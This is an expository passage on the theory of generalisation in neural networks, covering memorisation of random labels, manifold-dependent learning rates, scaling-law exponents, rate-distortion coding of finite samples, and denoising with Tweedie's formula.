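The expressive power of networks complicates the idea that they generalise because they keep patterns and discard noise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained standard networks on the relabelled photographs with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives their results for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or artificially varied images.

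| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (image network) | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (image network) | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

With random labels, nothing in a photograph helps to predict its label, so no rule could beat 10% on new images, which explains the low test scores. The third column is surprising because it shows that the networks memorised arbitrary labels for the whole training set, perfectly or almost perfectly. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels.

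Zhang and colleagues conclude that several standard explanations of generalisation cannot work. The size of the network and the range of functions it can compute cannot alone explain Inception's 86% test accuracy, because both are the same in the random-label experiment, where the gap between training and test accuracy is 90 percentage points. Any guarantee that depends only on such properties has to allow for that gap, so it guarantees almost nothing about test accuracy.

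They also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + D weights can match any labels for any n different inputs of D numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers, so 103,072 weights are enough. The networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

A network's ability to fit random labels has a limit. Telgarsky proves that once the number of examples is well above the number of weights times the square of the number of layers, every setting of the weights will almost certainly get at least a quarter of random yes-or-no labels wrong. Typical networks trained on datasets of typical size are far from that limit.

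When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So the networks learned the remaining pattern while also memorising the random labels. Networks trained only on true labels also fitted them perfectly and still generalised, so a perfect fit does not by itself prevent generalisation.

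If a network can represent both the pattern and the noise, we cannot tell from its capacity which of them it will learn. Achille and Soatto could distinguish real from random labels by measuring the information in the weights, because that information depends on what the network learned.

The training method may influence what a network learns. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples at a time. Zhang and colleagues show that for linear models this method always ends at a solution with small weights, although the training objective does not reward small weights.

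Another explanation is that ReLU networks fit gradual trends more easily than rapid wiggles, a tendency known as spectral bias. So noise made of rapid wiggles is harder to learn than the pattern. *Approximation is expensive* finds this explanation incomplete, because changing the activation function can remove the bias, with equal or better results on some image tasks.

### Why dimension makes learning expensive

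Estimation error depends strongly on dimension. If the only assumption is that the function is smooth, a learner has to predict the answer at a new point from nearby examples. The covering number of a region is the number of small pieces of a given size needed to cover it, and it shows how many examples the learner needs to have one near every point.

A square with sides of length 1 divides into 100 cells of side 0.1, while a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 divides into 10^10. This growth in the number of cells is called the curse of dimensionality. A million examples would leave at least 99.99% of the cube's cells empty. Even points in the same cell may not be close together, because opposite corners of a ten-dimensional cell are 0.32 apart.

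There are 2^784 black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. A rule that assigns a yes or no to each of them, with no pattern, takes 2^784 bits to write down, or about 10^236. No training set could provide that much information, so any rule a learner can find must have a far shorter description.

Smoothness is one kind of pattern. Roughly, a function has smoothness s = 1 if its slope is bounded, and s = 2 if the rate at which its slope changes is bounded. A learner with n noisy examples spread over a D-dimensional cube can divide the cube into cells of side h and fit a simple rule in each cell.

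- Large cells blur real variation. The error from blurring is about h^s, so its square is about h^(2s).
- Small cells contain few examples, about n·h^D each, so the noise in their answers does not average out. This contributes a squared error of about 1/(n·h^D).

The total is smallest when these two errors are about equal, which happens at h = n^(−1/(2s+D)). The squared error is then about

n^(−2s/(2s+D))

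No method can improve on this exponent for every function of smoothness s. The learner is a simple lossy compressor that keeps one local fit per cell, and the cells can be smaller when there is more data. It discards the individual readings and any real structure finer than h.

If the examples lie on a d-dimensional manifold, only about h^(−d) cells contain any of them, and each of those holds about n·h^d examples. The same balance then gives a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), with d in place of D. For s = 2, halving the squared error takes 2^((4+d)/4) times as much data.

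| Dimension | Data needed to halve the squared error (s = 2) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times as much |
| 10 | 11 times |
| 20 | 64 times |
| 40 | about 2,000 times |
| 100 | about 67 million times |
| 3,072 (every number in a CIFAR-10 image) | about 10^231 times |

For photographs, whose measured intrinsic dimension is mostly in the tens, the manifold reduces the data needed from an impossible amount to a large but attainable one. Smoothness can also reduce the amount needed. If D is 100 and s is 50, halving the error takes only four times the data.

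### Networks that reach the manifold rate

The learner with cells would need information about where the manifold is, or at least which cells contain data. A network starts without this information. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, credit Nakada and Imaizumi (2020) and Chen and others (2022) with showing that ordinary networks still reach rates that depend on d. They cite Schmidt-Hieber (2020) for the earlier kind of result, in which the rate depends on D.

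Havrilla and Liao extended the manifold rate to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They prove that the squared error is at most D·d²·n^(−2s/(2s+d)), apart from constants and logarithms. The ambient dimension D multiplies this bound but does not change how fast it shrinks as n grows. Their theorem applies only to manifolds with positive reach and to smoothness s up to 1, so it does not cover the s = 2 figures in the table.

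Their proof constructs a transformer that covers the manifold with overlapping patches, detects which patches contain the input, and converts the input to d coordinates on each of them. It then approximates the function on each of those patches and adds the results.

The size of this network also depends on d, because the number of attention heads (the components that combine information from different parts of the input) grows in proportion to (1/ε)^(d/s) as the permitted error ε shrinks. With s = 1, halving the error requires four times as many heads if d = 2 and about a million times as many if d = 20.

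To reach the best rate with n examples, the construction needs a number of heads that grows as n^(d/(2s+d)). For d = 20 and s = 1 that is n^0.91, so the network grows almost as fast as the dataset. At least in this theory, a network can generalise at the manifold rate without being small compared with its training set.

The theorem also assumes that the examples lie exactly on the manifold, that their answers contain no errors, and that training finds the best possible fit, so the optimisation error is zero.

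### Manifolds that stay hard to learn

Learning can be infeasible even when the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) constructs one-dimensional manifolds on which learning time grows exponentially with the ambient dimension D.

Each manifold is a smooth curve that passes near exponentially many corners of a D-dimensional cube. Each corner it visits differs from the last in a single coordinate. The function to learn is essentially a parity, which records whether an odd number of certain coordinates are close to 1. Changing one of those coordinates reverses the answer, so examples near other corners help little.

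Kiani and colleagues prove the result for learners that use only averages over the data, each known to limited accuracy. This covers most practical methods, including gradient-based training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they also prove a version without this restriction.

A network with one hidden layer, no wider than a fixed multiple of D, can compute the function, so the approximation error is zero. Networks of that size have limited capacity, so a moderate number of examples would in principle be enough to identify a good one. Training fails because the optimisation does not find it.

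The curve does not bend sharply, but it is extremely long, and covering it takes about (volume)/ε^d samples. Kiani and colleagues prove that learning is feasible when a moderate number of samples can cover the manifold. In their proof, the learner only has to copy the answer from the nearest example, because a network with moderate weights cannot change its output much over a short distance. They also show that a moderate number of samples is always enough to cover the manifold if d stays fixed while the reach grows faster than √D. In their hard examples, the reach grows more slowly than that.

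Their experiments agree with the theory. On a ten-dimensional sphere, networks learned from 1,000 examples at every ambient dimension tested. On the long curve, with a reach of 0.5, networks learned only when the ambient dimension was small, even with fresh examples at every training step. Kiani and colleagues expect real data to fall between these cases, since its dimension varies from place to place. Whether learning is provably feasible for such data is an open question.

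### Noise in every direction

Noise that pushes points off the manifold can also make the manifold harder to locate. Kiani and colleagues cite work by Genovese and others showing that the number of samples needed to locate a smooth manifold to within ε grows as (1/ε)^(d/2), up to a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on D. That is a good rate for small d, but Gaussian noise in all directions makes fine detail much harder to recover.

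Suppose the clean points gather in bands a distance ℓ apart, and the noise in each direction has standard deviation σ. The noise blurs the bands and multiplies their contrast by exp(−2π²σ²/ℓ²). The remaining contrast is detectable only if it exceeds the random fluctuations in a sample of n points, which are about 1/√n. So n must be at least about exp(4π²σ²/ℓ²).

A dozen samples are enough for bands 4σ apart. Bands 2σ apart require about 19,000, and bands σ apart require about 10^17. Halving the spacing raises the required number to its fourth power. Going from a million samples to a trillion reduces the smallest detectable spacing by only 29%.

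A low intrinsic dimension does not prevent this, because the blurring can happen across a single direction. The difficulty matters only for structure about as fine as the noise. In the mug example, the sensor's noise in any one direction is tiny compared with the loop, so the loop is easy to find.

### Do scaling exponents reveal the dimension?

If error rates depend on d, we should be able to estimate d from the performance of real networks. Researchers have found that the loss, a measure of error that training reduces, falls as N^(−α) over a wide range of network sizes, where N is the number of weights. They call this a scaling law.

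*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) again uses cells to explain the exponent α. Suppose a network uses its N weights to divide a d-dimensional manifold into N cells of side h, so that N = h^(−d). A ReLU network is linear within each cell, so its error on a smooth function is about h². The squared error is then about h⁴ = N^(−4/d), so α should be about 4/d. If the function has simpler structure, the loss can fall faster, so 4/d is a minimum for α.

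Sharma and Kaplan tested this with a random network, the teacher, that turned between 2 and 19 input numbers into an output. They trained other networks, the students, to imitate it from an unlimited supply of examples, which removes the estimation error. They estimated d from the distances between the students' internal representations, and the estimate closely matched 4/α.

Further tests with teacher networks supported the theory. Replacing the squared error with the error raised to another power p changed the exponent to about 2p/d, as predicted. When the teacher added together separate functions of three and six inputs, the exponent depended on the larger of the two dimensions rather than their sum. The theory also matched networks trained on CIFAR-10 well, although overfitting made that exponent harder to measure.

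Language models did not match the predicted exponent of 4/d. Their exponent was about 0.076, which means that halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many weights. That exponent implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in the final layer of a small GPT-2 model. This is consistent with 4/d as a minimum exponent, but that is a much weaker test. Sharma and Kaplan also measured between 50 and 80 in the outputs of the first attention layer, but they did not count this as a success because those early outputs do not contain everything the model uses to predict the next token. Within a single passage of text, the estimate was about 7.

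Havrilla and Liao report better agreement for the amount of data. Their theory, with s = 1, predicts an exponent of 2/(2+d). They trained language models with 125 million weights on three datasets and found exponents within 0.02 of the predictions. The exponents for network size agreed less closely. A margin of 0.02 is fairly wide for numbers this small. If d were 20, the predicted exponent would be 0.091, and any d from 17 to 26 would give a value within 0.02 of that.

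The conversion from exponent to dimension is not settled either. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses 2/α instead of 4/α, so the exponent of 0.076 gives a dimension of 26 instead of 53. The same formula gives about 6 for results from Chinchilla, a later study that trained language models on more data relative to their size. The paper presents these only as order-of-magnitude estimates, because an exponent also depends on optimisation and the supply of data.

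*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) explains the exponents without any manifold. It starts with how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance k between them, roughly as k^(−β). With P tokens of training data, a model can detect only correlations stronger than about 1/√P, so it can use tokens up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). When the model can see k earlier tokens, the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as k^(−γ). The loss therefore falls towards its minimum as P^(−γ/(2β)).

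Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ and β on two collections of text, one of short stories and one of Wikipedia articles, and then trained language models from scratch on each. The predicted exponents matched the observed ones well, especially when the models could process long stretches of text. They had to estimate γ from trained models because counting long word sequences is infeasible, but different architectures gave consistent values. They state that no earlier theory could predict these exponents for a modern language model on natural text, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Havrilla and Liao's result.

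*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) studies networks that learn random walks on graphs. The data are sequences of discrete tokens with no obvious manifold, so the explanation from dimension does not seem to apply. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that general mechanisms set the exponents, and that changing the data changes only the constants in front of them. This hypothesis still needs full verification, but if it is right, an exponent contains no information about the dimension d. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that exponents can depend on how researchers prepare the data and on whether a network learns its own features. It also warns that the power law itself may sometimes result from fitting too rigid a formula.

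The theory is easier to test when the intrinsic dimension d is known in advance. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) applies it to networks that approximate amplitudes, the quantities from which physicists calculate the probabilities of particle interactions. In this case d equals the number of degrees of freedom of the interaction, so researchers don't have to estimate it from the distances between neighbouring data points.

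*Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines modular addition, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The inputs form a finite set with a symmetry but no manifold, so their intrinsic dimension is undefined. Dimension estimators still give plausible numbers when the data are slightly perturbed. The scaling exponent looks stable for a clock of one size but changes by about half when the size changes. A single match between an estimated dimension and a fitted exponent is therefore weak evidence that a manifold explains either.

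## Why a finite sample must be coded with some error

The learning rates in the last section assume a manifold and give the number of examples needed to learn a function on it. In practice a learner has only a finite list of examples, which infinitely many distributions could have produced. Buchanan and colleagues base their case for lossy compression on this problem. They argue that the usual measures of simplicity cannot identify the right distribution, but that a measure allowing a small error in each data point can.

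### Four explanations of one sample

They consider four distributions that could explain a sample of N examples:

- the empirical distribution, which gives each example probability 1/N and everything else probability zero;
- a round Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) wide enough to contain all the examples;
- a Gaussian stretched to match the spread of the examples in each direction;
- a distribution close to the one that really produced them.

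Every probability distribution yields a code, so we can score each candidate distribution by the number of bits its code uses. With 1,000 examples, the empirical distribution's code can describe each one by its index, which takes about 10 bits. But its code cannot describe new examples, because the empirical distribution gives them probability zero. The round Gaussian can describe any new example but wastes many bits, the stretched Gaussian wastes fewer, and the distribution close to the truth wastes the fewest.

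Buchanan and colleagues conclude that a learner should look for the distribution that gives the shortest code for data from the true source, rather than the one with the lowest entropy. Because the learner doesn't have the true source, it needs a score that it can calculate from its sample and that does not reward copying the sample.

### Why dimension, volume and entropy fail

Three natural measures of a distribution's simplicity are the dimension of the region where its probability lies, the volume of that region, and the distribution's entropy.

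Choosing the candidate distribution with the lowest dimension always selects the empirical distribution, because a finite set of points has dimension zero. Volume cannot distinguish the candidates, since a short straight line, a long tangled curve and any finite set of points all have zero area in the plane.

The usual version of entropy for continuous data is differential entropy. For data spread evenly over a region, it is the logarithm of the region's volume. Data spread evenly over a strip 1 unit long and 1/1,024 wide has a differential entropy of −10 bits. Narrowing the strip to a millionth of a unit lowers this to about −20 bits, and reducing it to a line gives minus infinity. Every other curve in the plane also gives minus infinity, however long or tangled it is.

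The ordinary entropy of the sample does not reveal its structure either, because it ignores the distances between points. Eight equally likely points have an entropy of 3 bits whether they are evenly spaced or bunched into two tight clusters, even though the clusters suggest a source with two parts.

These failures occur only when the data lie exactly on a thin surface. Sensor noise gives photographs some thickness in every direction, so their differential entropy is finite and can again be used to rank candidate distributions, but it mostly measures the noise. In the mug example, recording the sensor noise exactly takes about 3 bits per pixel, or 12,500 bits per photograph.

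### The rate-distortion function

The remedy that Buchanan and colleagues propose is to fix an allowed error ε and ask how many bits a code needs if it may rebuild each data point x as a nearby point x̂. The answer is the rate-distortion function:

R_ε(x) = the smallest I(x; x̂) among all ways of producing x̂ from x for which the average of ‖x − x̂‖² is at most ε²

Here ‖x − x̂‖ is the ordinary distance between the point and its reconstruction. Claude Shannon proved that this minimum is the lowest rate a code can approach when it encodes many data points together. Increasing ε never raises this minimum.

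For a single number with a Gaussian distribution of variance σ² (the average squared distance from the mean), the rate is ½ log₂(σ²/ε²) as long as ε is below σ. Halving ε therefore adds one bit to the rate. If ε is σ or more, the rate is zero, because the decoder can always return the mean and keep the error within ε.

With several independent directions, the code has to divide its error among them. The best division, called water-filling, allows a squared error of κ in every direction whose variance is above κ. A direction whose variance is below κ gets no bits, so its error is its whole variance. The level κ is chosen so that the errors add up to ε². The table shows this for three directions with variances 4, 1 and 0.01.

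| Water level κ | Allowed error ε | Bits for variance 4 | Bits for variance 1 | Bits for variance 0.01 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 2.66 | 1.66 | 0 | 4.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.055 | 5.98 | 4.98 | 1.66 | 12.63 |

At level 0.1 the code describes a three-dimensional cloud as if it were two-dimensional. In this sense, lossy coding finds low-dimensional structure and discards noise.

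But water-filling discards whatever varies little, whether it is noise or useful for prediction. A hairline fracture changes an X-ray image much less than the patient's position does, so a code that minimises squared error would drop the fracture first.

### Counting balls

The rate for data on a curved surface usually has no formula, but we can build a simple code by covering the surface with balls of radius ε, numbering the balls, and storing each data point as the number of a ball that contains it. The decoder returns the centre of that ball. If the covering takes N_ε balls, this code uses log₂ N_ε bits per point.

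This proves the easy half of Buchanan and colleagues' theorem connecting compression with geometry, that R_ε(x) ≤ log₂ N_ε for any data confined to a closed region of limited size. The other half gives a lower bound of log₂ N_ε minus a term of order D, the ambient dimension. This lower bound requires data spread uniformly over a set of spheres that lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces. Buchanan and colleagues expect the result to extend to all sets with positive reach, but leave that for future work.

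The rate can be far below the logarithm of the ball count when the data are not uniform. Suppose a surface needs 1,024 balls to cover it, but 99% of the data fall in one of them. Labels of equal length take 10 bits per point, but a code with a very short label for that ball needs about 0.2 bits per point on average.

The term of order D also weakens the lower bound. In the proof it is about 1.6 bits per ambient dimension, or 4,900 bits for a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 numbers. On a 30-dimensional surface, halving ε multiplies the number of balls by about 2³⁰, which adds only 30 bits. The lower bound would therefore stay below zero until ε had been halved about 160 times, making it far finer than the precision of pixel values. For photographs, the lower bound gives no information at any realistic error.

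Other results suggest that the weakness lies in the proof. *Lossy Compression of General Random Variables* (2021) derives a lower bound for data on a sphere. As the error shrinks, this bound approaches the standard one for data of the same dimension as the sphere's surface. *Generative Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory on Riemannian Manifolds* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a receiver that uses the message to generate a plausible output within a set distance of the original. For uniform data on a sphere of dimension d, with d at least 2, it finds the exact rate in the limit where the probability of exceeding that distance approaches zero. In this limit, d extra bits cut the distance by more than half, so the number of bits needed for greater precision depends on the intrinsic dimension d.

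The mug photographs take far more bits to code once ε falls below the noise level. Each noisy photograph lies about 128 units from the clean loop, which is about 115,000 units long. With ε at 150, roughly 740 balls centred on the loop cover the photographs, so each one takes less than 10 bits. With ε at 64, the code must also describe much of the sensor noise, and each photograph takes over 4,000 bits. With ε at 16,320, one ball covers every possible photograph of that size, so the code needs no bits.

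### Three regimes

A finite sample can also be coded by numbering its N examples, which takes log₂ N bits for each. Buchanan and colleagues describe three regimes. In the memorisation regime, ε is extremely small, so every example needs its own ball and numbering the examples gives the shortest code. In the lazy regime, ε is extremely large, so one ball covers everything and the rate is zero. Between the two is what they informally call the generalisation regime, where the shortest code follows the shape of the data.

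A point can be coded by its place in a list of the examples or by the disc that contains it in a covering of the surface. Which code is shorter depends on how densely the examples fill the surface. Suppose points fall at random in a square with sides of length 1, and ε is 0.05. About 150 discs of that radius cover the square, plus a few more at the edges. With 100 points, the list code is shorter. With a million points, the list takes 20 bits per point and the covering between 7 and 8. Buchanan and colleagues relate this change to percolation, the density at which overlapping discs around the points first join into one connected cluster. At that density the discs still leave about a third of the plane uncovered, so percolation and full coverage happen at different densities.

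In higher dimensions the middle regime is much harder to reach with balls. Covering a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 40 million balls of radius 0.5. A million examples from such a cube are therefore too few for the covering to give a shorter code than the list, even when the allowed error is half the width of the cube. Measured dimensions for photographs are mostly in the tens, so balls alone would leave a photograph collection in the memorisation regime at any useful precision. A shorter code needs larger building blocks, such as lines, planes or other smooth shapes, that can each describe many distant examples.

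### Two lines and a plane

The main example in the textbook uses such building blocks. It consists of 358 points near two lines and a plane in three-dimensional space, with Gaussian noise added. The code may divide the points into groups and describe each group as a separate Gaussian cloud. The cost per point in a group is approximately

½ [log₂(1 + Dλ₁/ε²) + … + log₂(1 + Dλ_D/ε²)]

where λ₁ to λ_D are the group's variances along its main directions. This is a little above the exact Gaussian rate (4.99 bits instead of 4.32 for the variances in the water-filling table at ε = 0.46), but it works for any ε. Each point also needs a label for its group.

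Ma, Derksen and colleagues (2006), in *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression*, introduced an algorithm that searches for the grouping that takes the fewest bits to code. It starts with every point in its own group, repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger saves the most bits, and stops when no merger saves any. It doesn't need to be given the number of groups or their dimensions.

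When ε is near the level of the added noise, the algorithm finds three groups: the two lines and the plane. With a much smaller ε it leaves the points separate, and with a much larger one it puts them all in one group. As ε varies, the algorithm switches abruptly between these outcomes.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose half the points lie near a horizontal plane and a quarter lie near each of two steep lines. The points have variance 0.1 in each direction along their plane or line, and the noise has variance 0.0001 in each direction. The variance of the whole cloud is about 0.05 in every direction. The table gives the average number of bits per point, including the bits for the group labels.

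| Allowed error ε | Every point separate | Three groups | One group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.8 | 21.3 | 25.8 |
| 0.017 (total noise) | 13.7 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

The correct grouping takes the fewest bits only in the middle row. Buchanan and colleagues infer from such cases that quantisation (rounding to a limited precision) "seems to be becoming necessary" for learning a continuous distribution from a finite sample. They acknowledge that this phenomenon lacks a rigorous theory and that they know of no rigorous justification for the sharp transitions.

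Ma and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, under suitable conditions, choosing the model with the lowest lossy coding rate leads to the right model as the sample grows without limit. They note that such results are of limited use for small samples. Their own algorithm is not guaranteed to find the grouping that takes the fewest bits to code, and in their experience its success depends mainly on the density of the points relative to ε².

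### The cost of the codebook

The first row of the table depends on which bits are counted. A code that refers to examples by number works only if the decoder already has a list of the examples, and the figures above do not count the bits needed to describe that list. More precisely, they leave out the bits that describe the directions of each group, which for a group of one contain most of the information about the point.

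Ma and colleagues count the bits needed to encode the directions by multiplying the rate by the number of points in the group plus D, the number of dimensions. Buchanan and colleagues mention this version in a footnote but leave out the extra bits for simplicity. These bits lengthen the code for a group of 100 points in three dimensions by only 3%, but they make the code for a group of one four times as long, not counting its label.

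When we include the bits needed to describe the list, the code lengths at ε = 0.001 become 45.9 bits for separate points, 21.8 for three groups and 26.0 for one group. The correct grouping now has the shortest code, even though ε is far below the noise. Memorising looked efficient at small errors because the earlier code lengths left out the bits for the list.

The merging algorithm can still end with separate points in such a case, because merging one pair may lengthen the code even when a complete regrouping would shorten it. Ma and colleagues also observed that the number of groups does not have to fall steadily as ε rises. The sequence from memorising to generalising to a single ball is therefore not a general law, and part of it can come from how the code length is counted and from the search method.

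### Whether finite precision forces the choice

Buchanan and colleagues also give a more basic argument for lossy coding, using a source that produces either e (2.71828…) or π (3.14159…) with equal probability. Its entropy is one bit, but no finite machine can write out either number in full. They conclude that any code a computer can run must round its data to some precision ε. Ma and colleagues make the same point about real-valued data in general.

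Sensors must do some rounding to record a continuous quantity, but this alone does not justify lossy compression in learning, because the dataset that reaches the learner is already a finite list of digits. A raw CIFAR-10 image takes exactly 24,576 bits, and a lossless format can shorten that without changing any pixels. A decoder can even print e and π to any number of digits if it holds a short program for each.

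Computer arithmetic is also far too precise to set the error the argument requires. In the example of the lines and the plane, it would allow an ε well below 0.001. Rounding at that level would leave all the noise in the data and would favour memorising unless the bits describing the codebook are also counted. The conclusion needs an ε close to the size of the noise, which has to come from something other than the limits of the machine, such as knowledge of the sensor.

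Ma and colleagues let the user choose ε, and point out that different values reveal groupings at different scales. They also mention that one could choose ε automatically by adding mn log ε to the total code length, where m is the number of points and n the number of coordinates. A code with error ε leaves a remainder in each coordinate, and storing those remainders to a fixed, fine precision takes about mn log ε bits plus a constant. With this term added, the total is close to the length of an exact description of the data.

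### Exact codes and prior assumptions

An exact code can also reveal the three shapes. Suppose the file records each coordinate of the same invented data to the nearest 0.001. Describing all the points as one cloud takes about 29.6 bits per point, and a plain list of coordinates takes about 30. Describing them as three groups and then recording every point exactly, noise included, takes about 25.1. Over 358 points, this saves about 1,600 bits compared with the single cloud, several times the number needed to describe the additional groups.

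This comparison does not require an ε near the noise level, and the decoder recovers the data exactly. The noise takes many bits to describe under every model, so it does not affect which model gives the shortest code. Buchanan and colleagues remark in a footnote that the only way to encode arbitrary real-valued samples precisely is to memorise every one. That may hold for arbitrary numbers, but data with a pattern can be coded exactly in fewer bits than a list of the samples would take, as with the straight line and the plus or minus signs in the first section.

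A learner can also exclude the empirical distribution before it sees any data. A learner that considers only straight lines, or only single Gaussians, cannot choose a distribution made of isolated points. More flexible families need further limits. A mixture of several Gaussians can centre one of them on a single example and shrink its width towards zero, which makes that example's probability density grow without limit while the other Gaussians cover the rest. Buchanan and colleagues describe the empirical distribution as a mixture of Gaussians of zero width. To keep widths from shrinking to zero, the learner can set a minimum width, which acts much like ε, or adopt a prior, a set of initial probabilities that makes tiny widths unlikely.

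Whether these restrictions count as lossy compression depends on what the learner is compressing. A fitted line alone loses some of the information in the data, but the line and the leftover errors together reproduce the data exactly.

A third case, the kernel density estimate, fits neither description well. It places a small Gaussian on every training example and averages them, so it discards nothing but gives some probability to new points nearby. Buchanan and colleagues describe well-trained diffusion models similarly, with a ball of radius ε around each example, and interpret this as lossy coding. One could equally describe it as a complete record of the sample plus an assumption that new data will resemble the old. If every such model counts as lossy, the claim that generalisation needs lossy compression is close to true by definition, because any model that gives probability to new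 points must differ from the empirical distribution.

*Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) uses "lossy compression" in another sense. It treats the training set as a compressed message about the true source, the learning algorithm as the decoder, and the model's error on new data as the distortion. Known limits on short codes then give minimum values for the error and for the number of examples. A finite sample forces some error because it cannot specify the source completely. However, the error is in the learner's picture of the source, and these limits do not require the learner to discard anything from its examples.

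The learner can choose the width of the kernel estimate by testing on held-out examples, without knowing how large the noise is. If the width is too small, a new point ten widths from its nearest example takes about 72 more bits to encode than a point right on top of one. If the width is too large, the estimate spreads probability over regions with no data, and every point takes more bits than it should. The best width balances these two sources of extra bits.

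## How removing noise recovers the manifold

The kernel estimate at the end of the last section spreads each example equally in every direction, even though the data may vary in only a few. A learner that can distinguish the directions of the manifold from the others can remove most of the noise and lose little of the signal.

### A plane in a hundred dimensions

Suppose the clean data lie on a plane (d = 2) in a 100-dimensional space (D = 100). The instrument adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate. The average squared noise is 0.01 per coordinate and 1 in total, so a noisy point lies about 1 unit from its clean version.

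This noise has the same distribution in every direction, so we can rotate the axes until two of them lie in the plane. The clean point's coordinate is zero along each of the other 98 axes, so anything the instrument records there is noise. Projecting the noisy point onto the plane sets those 98 coordinates to zero. This leaves only the noise along the plane's two axes, whose squared length averages 0.02, and the typical distance from the clean point falls from 1 to 0.14. In general, projection reduces the average squared error from Dσ² to dσ².

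A learner that also knows how the clean data spread out within the plane can remove a little more. Say the data are Gaussian and centred on zero, with variance λⱼ along axis uⱼ. The estimate of the clean point x that has the smallest average squared error, given the noisy point y, is

x̂ = the sum over all axes of [λⱼ / (λⱼ + σ²)] (uⱼ·y) uⱼ

The estimator shrinks each coordinate towards zero by multiplying it by the fraction of its variance that is signal. With λ = 1 the factor is 0.99, so the coordinate barely changes. With λ = 0.01, equal to the noise variance, the factor is ½ and the average squared error along that axis falls from 0.01 to 0.005. With λ = 0 the factor is 0, which removes the coordinate, as projection does. Martin, Gagneux and colleagues call this the Wiener estimator in *Beyond the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) and note that it is the best linear estimate for any data with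 these variances.

The learner can estimate the plane from its noisy examples by taking the two directions in which they vary most. If the clean data have variance 1 along both axes of the plane, estimating it from 100 noisy examples reduces the squared error to about 0.04, and using 1,000 reduces it to about 0.022. This works even though each example is one unit away from its clean version, because the errors point in random directions while the clean data all lie in the plane.

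### Tweedie's formula

For data that are not Gaussian, or that lie on a curved surface, the best denoiser is still known exactly:

E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

The left side is the average of all the clean points that could have produced y, weighted by how likely each one is given y. On the right, p_σ is the probability density of the noisy data. Its logarithm has a slope in each of the D coordinates, and the list of these slopes, ∇ log p_σ(y), is the score. The best guess is the noisy point plus σ² times the score, which moves it towards places where noisy data are more common. Statisticians usually call this Tweedie's formula. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, credit it to Robbins (1956) and Miyasawa (1961).

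The formula gives the shrinkage rule for Gaussian data. Along an axis where the clean data have variance λ, the noisy data have variance λ + σ², and the slope of their log density at y is −y/(λ + σ²). Adding σ² times that slope to y gives λy/(λ + σ²).

The right side of the formula contains only the density of the noisy data, so a learner could in principle denoise without seeing a clean example, provided that the noise is Gaussian and its size is known. The formula also implies that a network that has learned to denoise has learned the score.

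Denoising gives a point close to the manifold only when the noise is small compared with the distance over which the manifold bends. The best denoiser, measured by mean squared error, returns the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and an average of points on a curved surface can lie off the surface. If the noise on a photograph of a mug is light, those clean images all show the mug at nearly the same angle, and their average looks like one of them. If the noise is very heavy, the mug could be at any angle, and the average is a blur with the handle smeared all the way round.

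A good denoiser also gives an estimate of the data's local dimension, which comes from how much its output moves when the noisy point moves slightly. In the plane example, a small move along the plane shifts the output by 99% as much, and a move in any of the other 98 directions does not shift it at all. Adding up these responses over all 100 directions gives 1.98, close to the true dimension of 2. Kadkhodaie and colleagues prove that for the best denoiser, σ² times the average of this sum equals the average squared error, so for a given σ, the error is low when the output responds to few directions.

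### Compressing noisy data removes the noise

Buchanan and colleagues present denoising and lossy coding as forms of one principle. A theorem in Weissman and Ordentlich (2005) makes part of that connection exact. Isik and Weissman (2022) base a training method on that theorem in *Lossy Compression of Noisy Data for Private and Data-Efficient Learning*.

The theorem applies when noisy data are compressed with the best possible lossy code and the allowed error is exactly as large as the noise. For Gaussian noise, this means an average squared error of σ² per coordinate. The noisy signal and its reconstruction then have the same joint distribution as the noisy signal and the clean signal. Each reconstruction is, in effect, a random draw from the clean signals that could have produced the noisy one.

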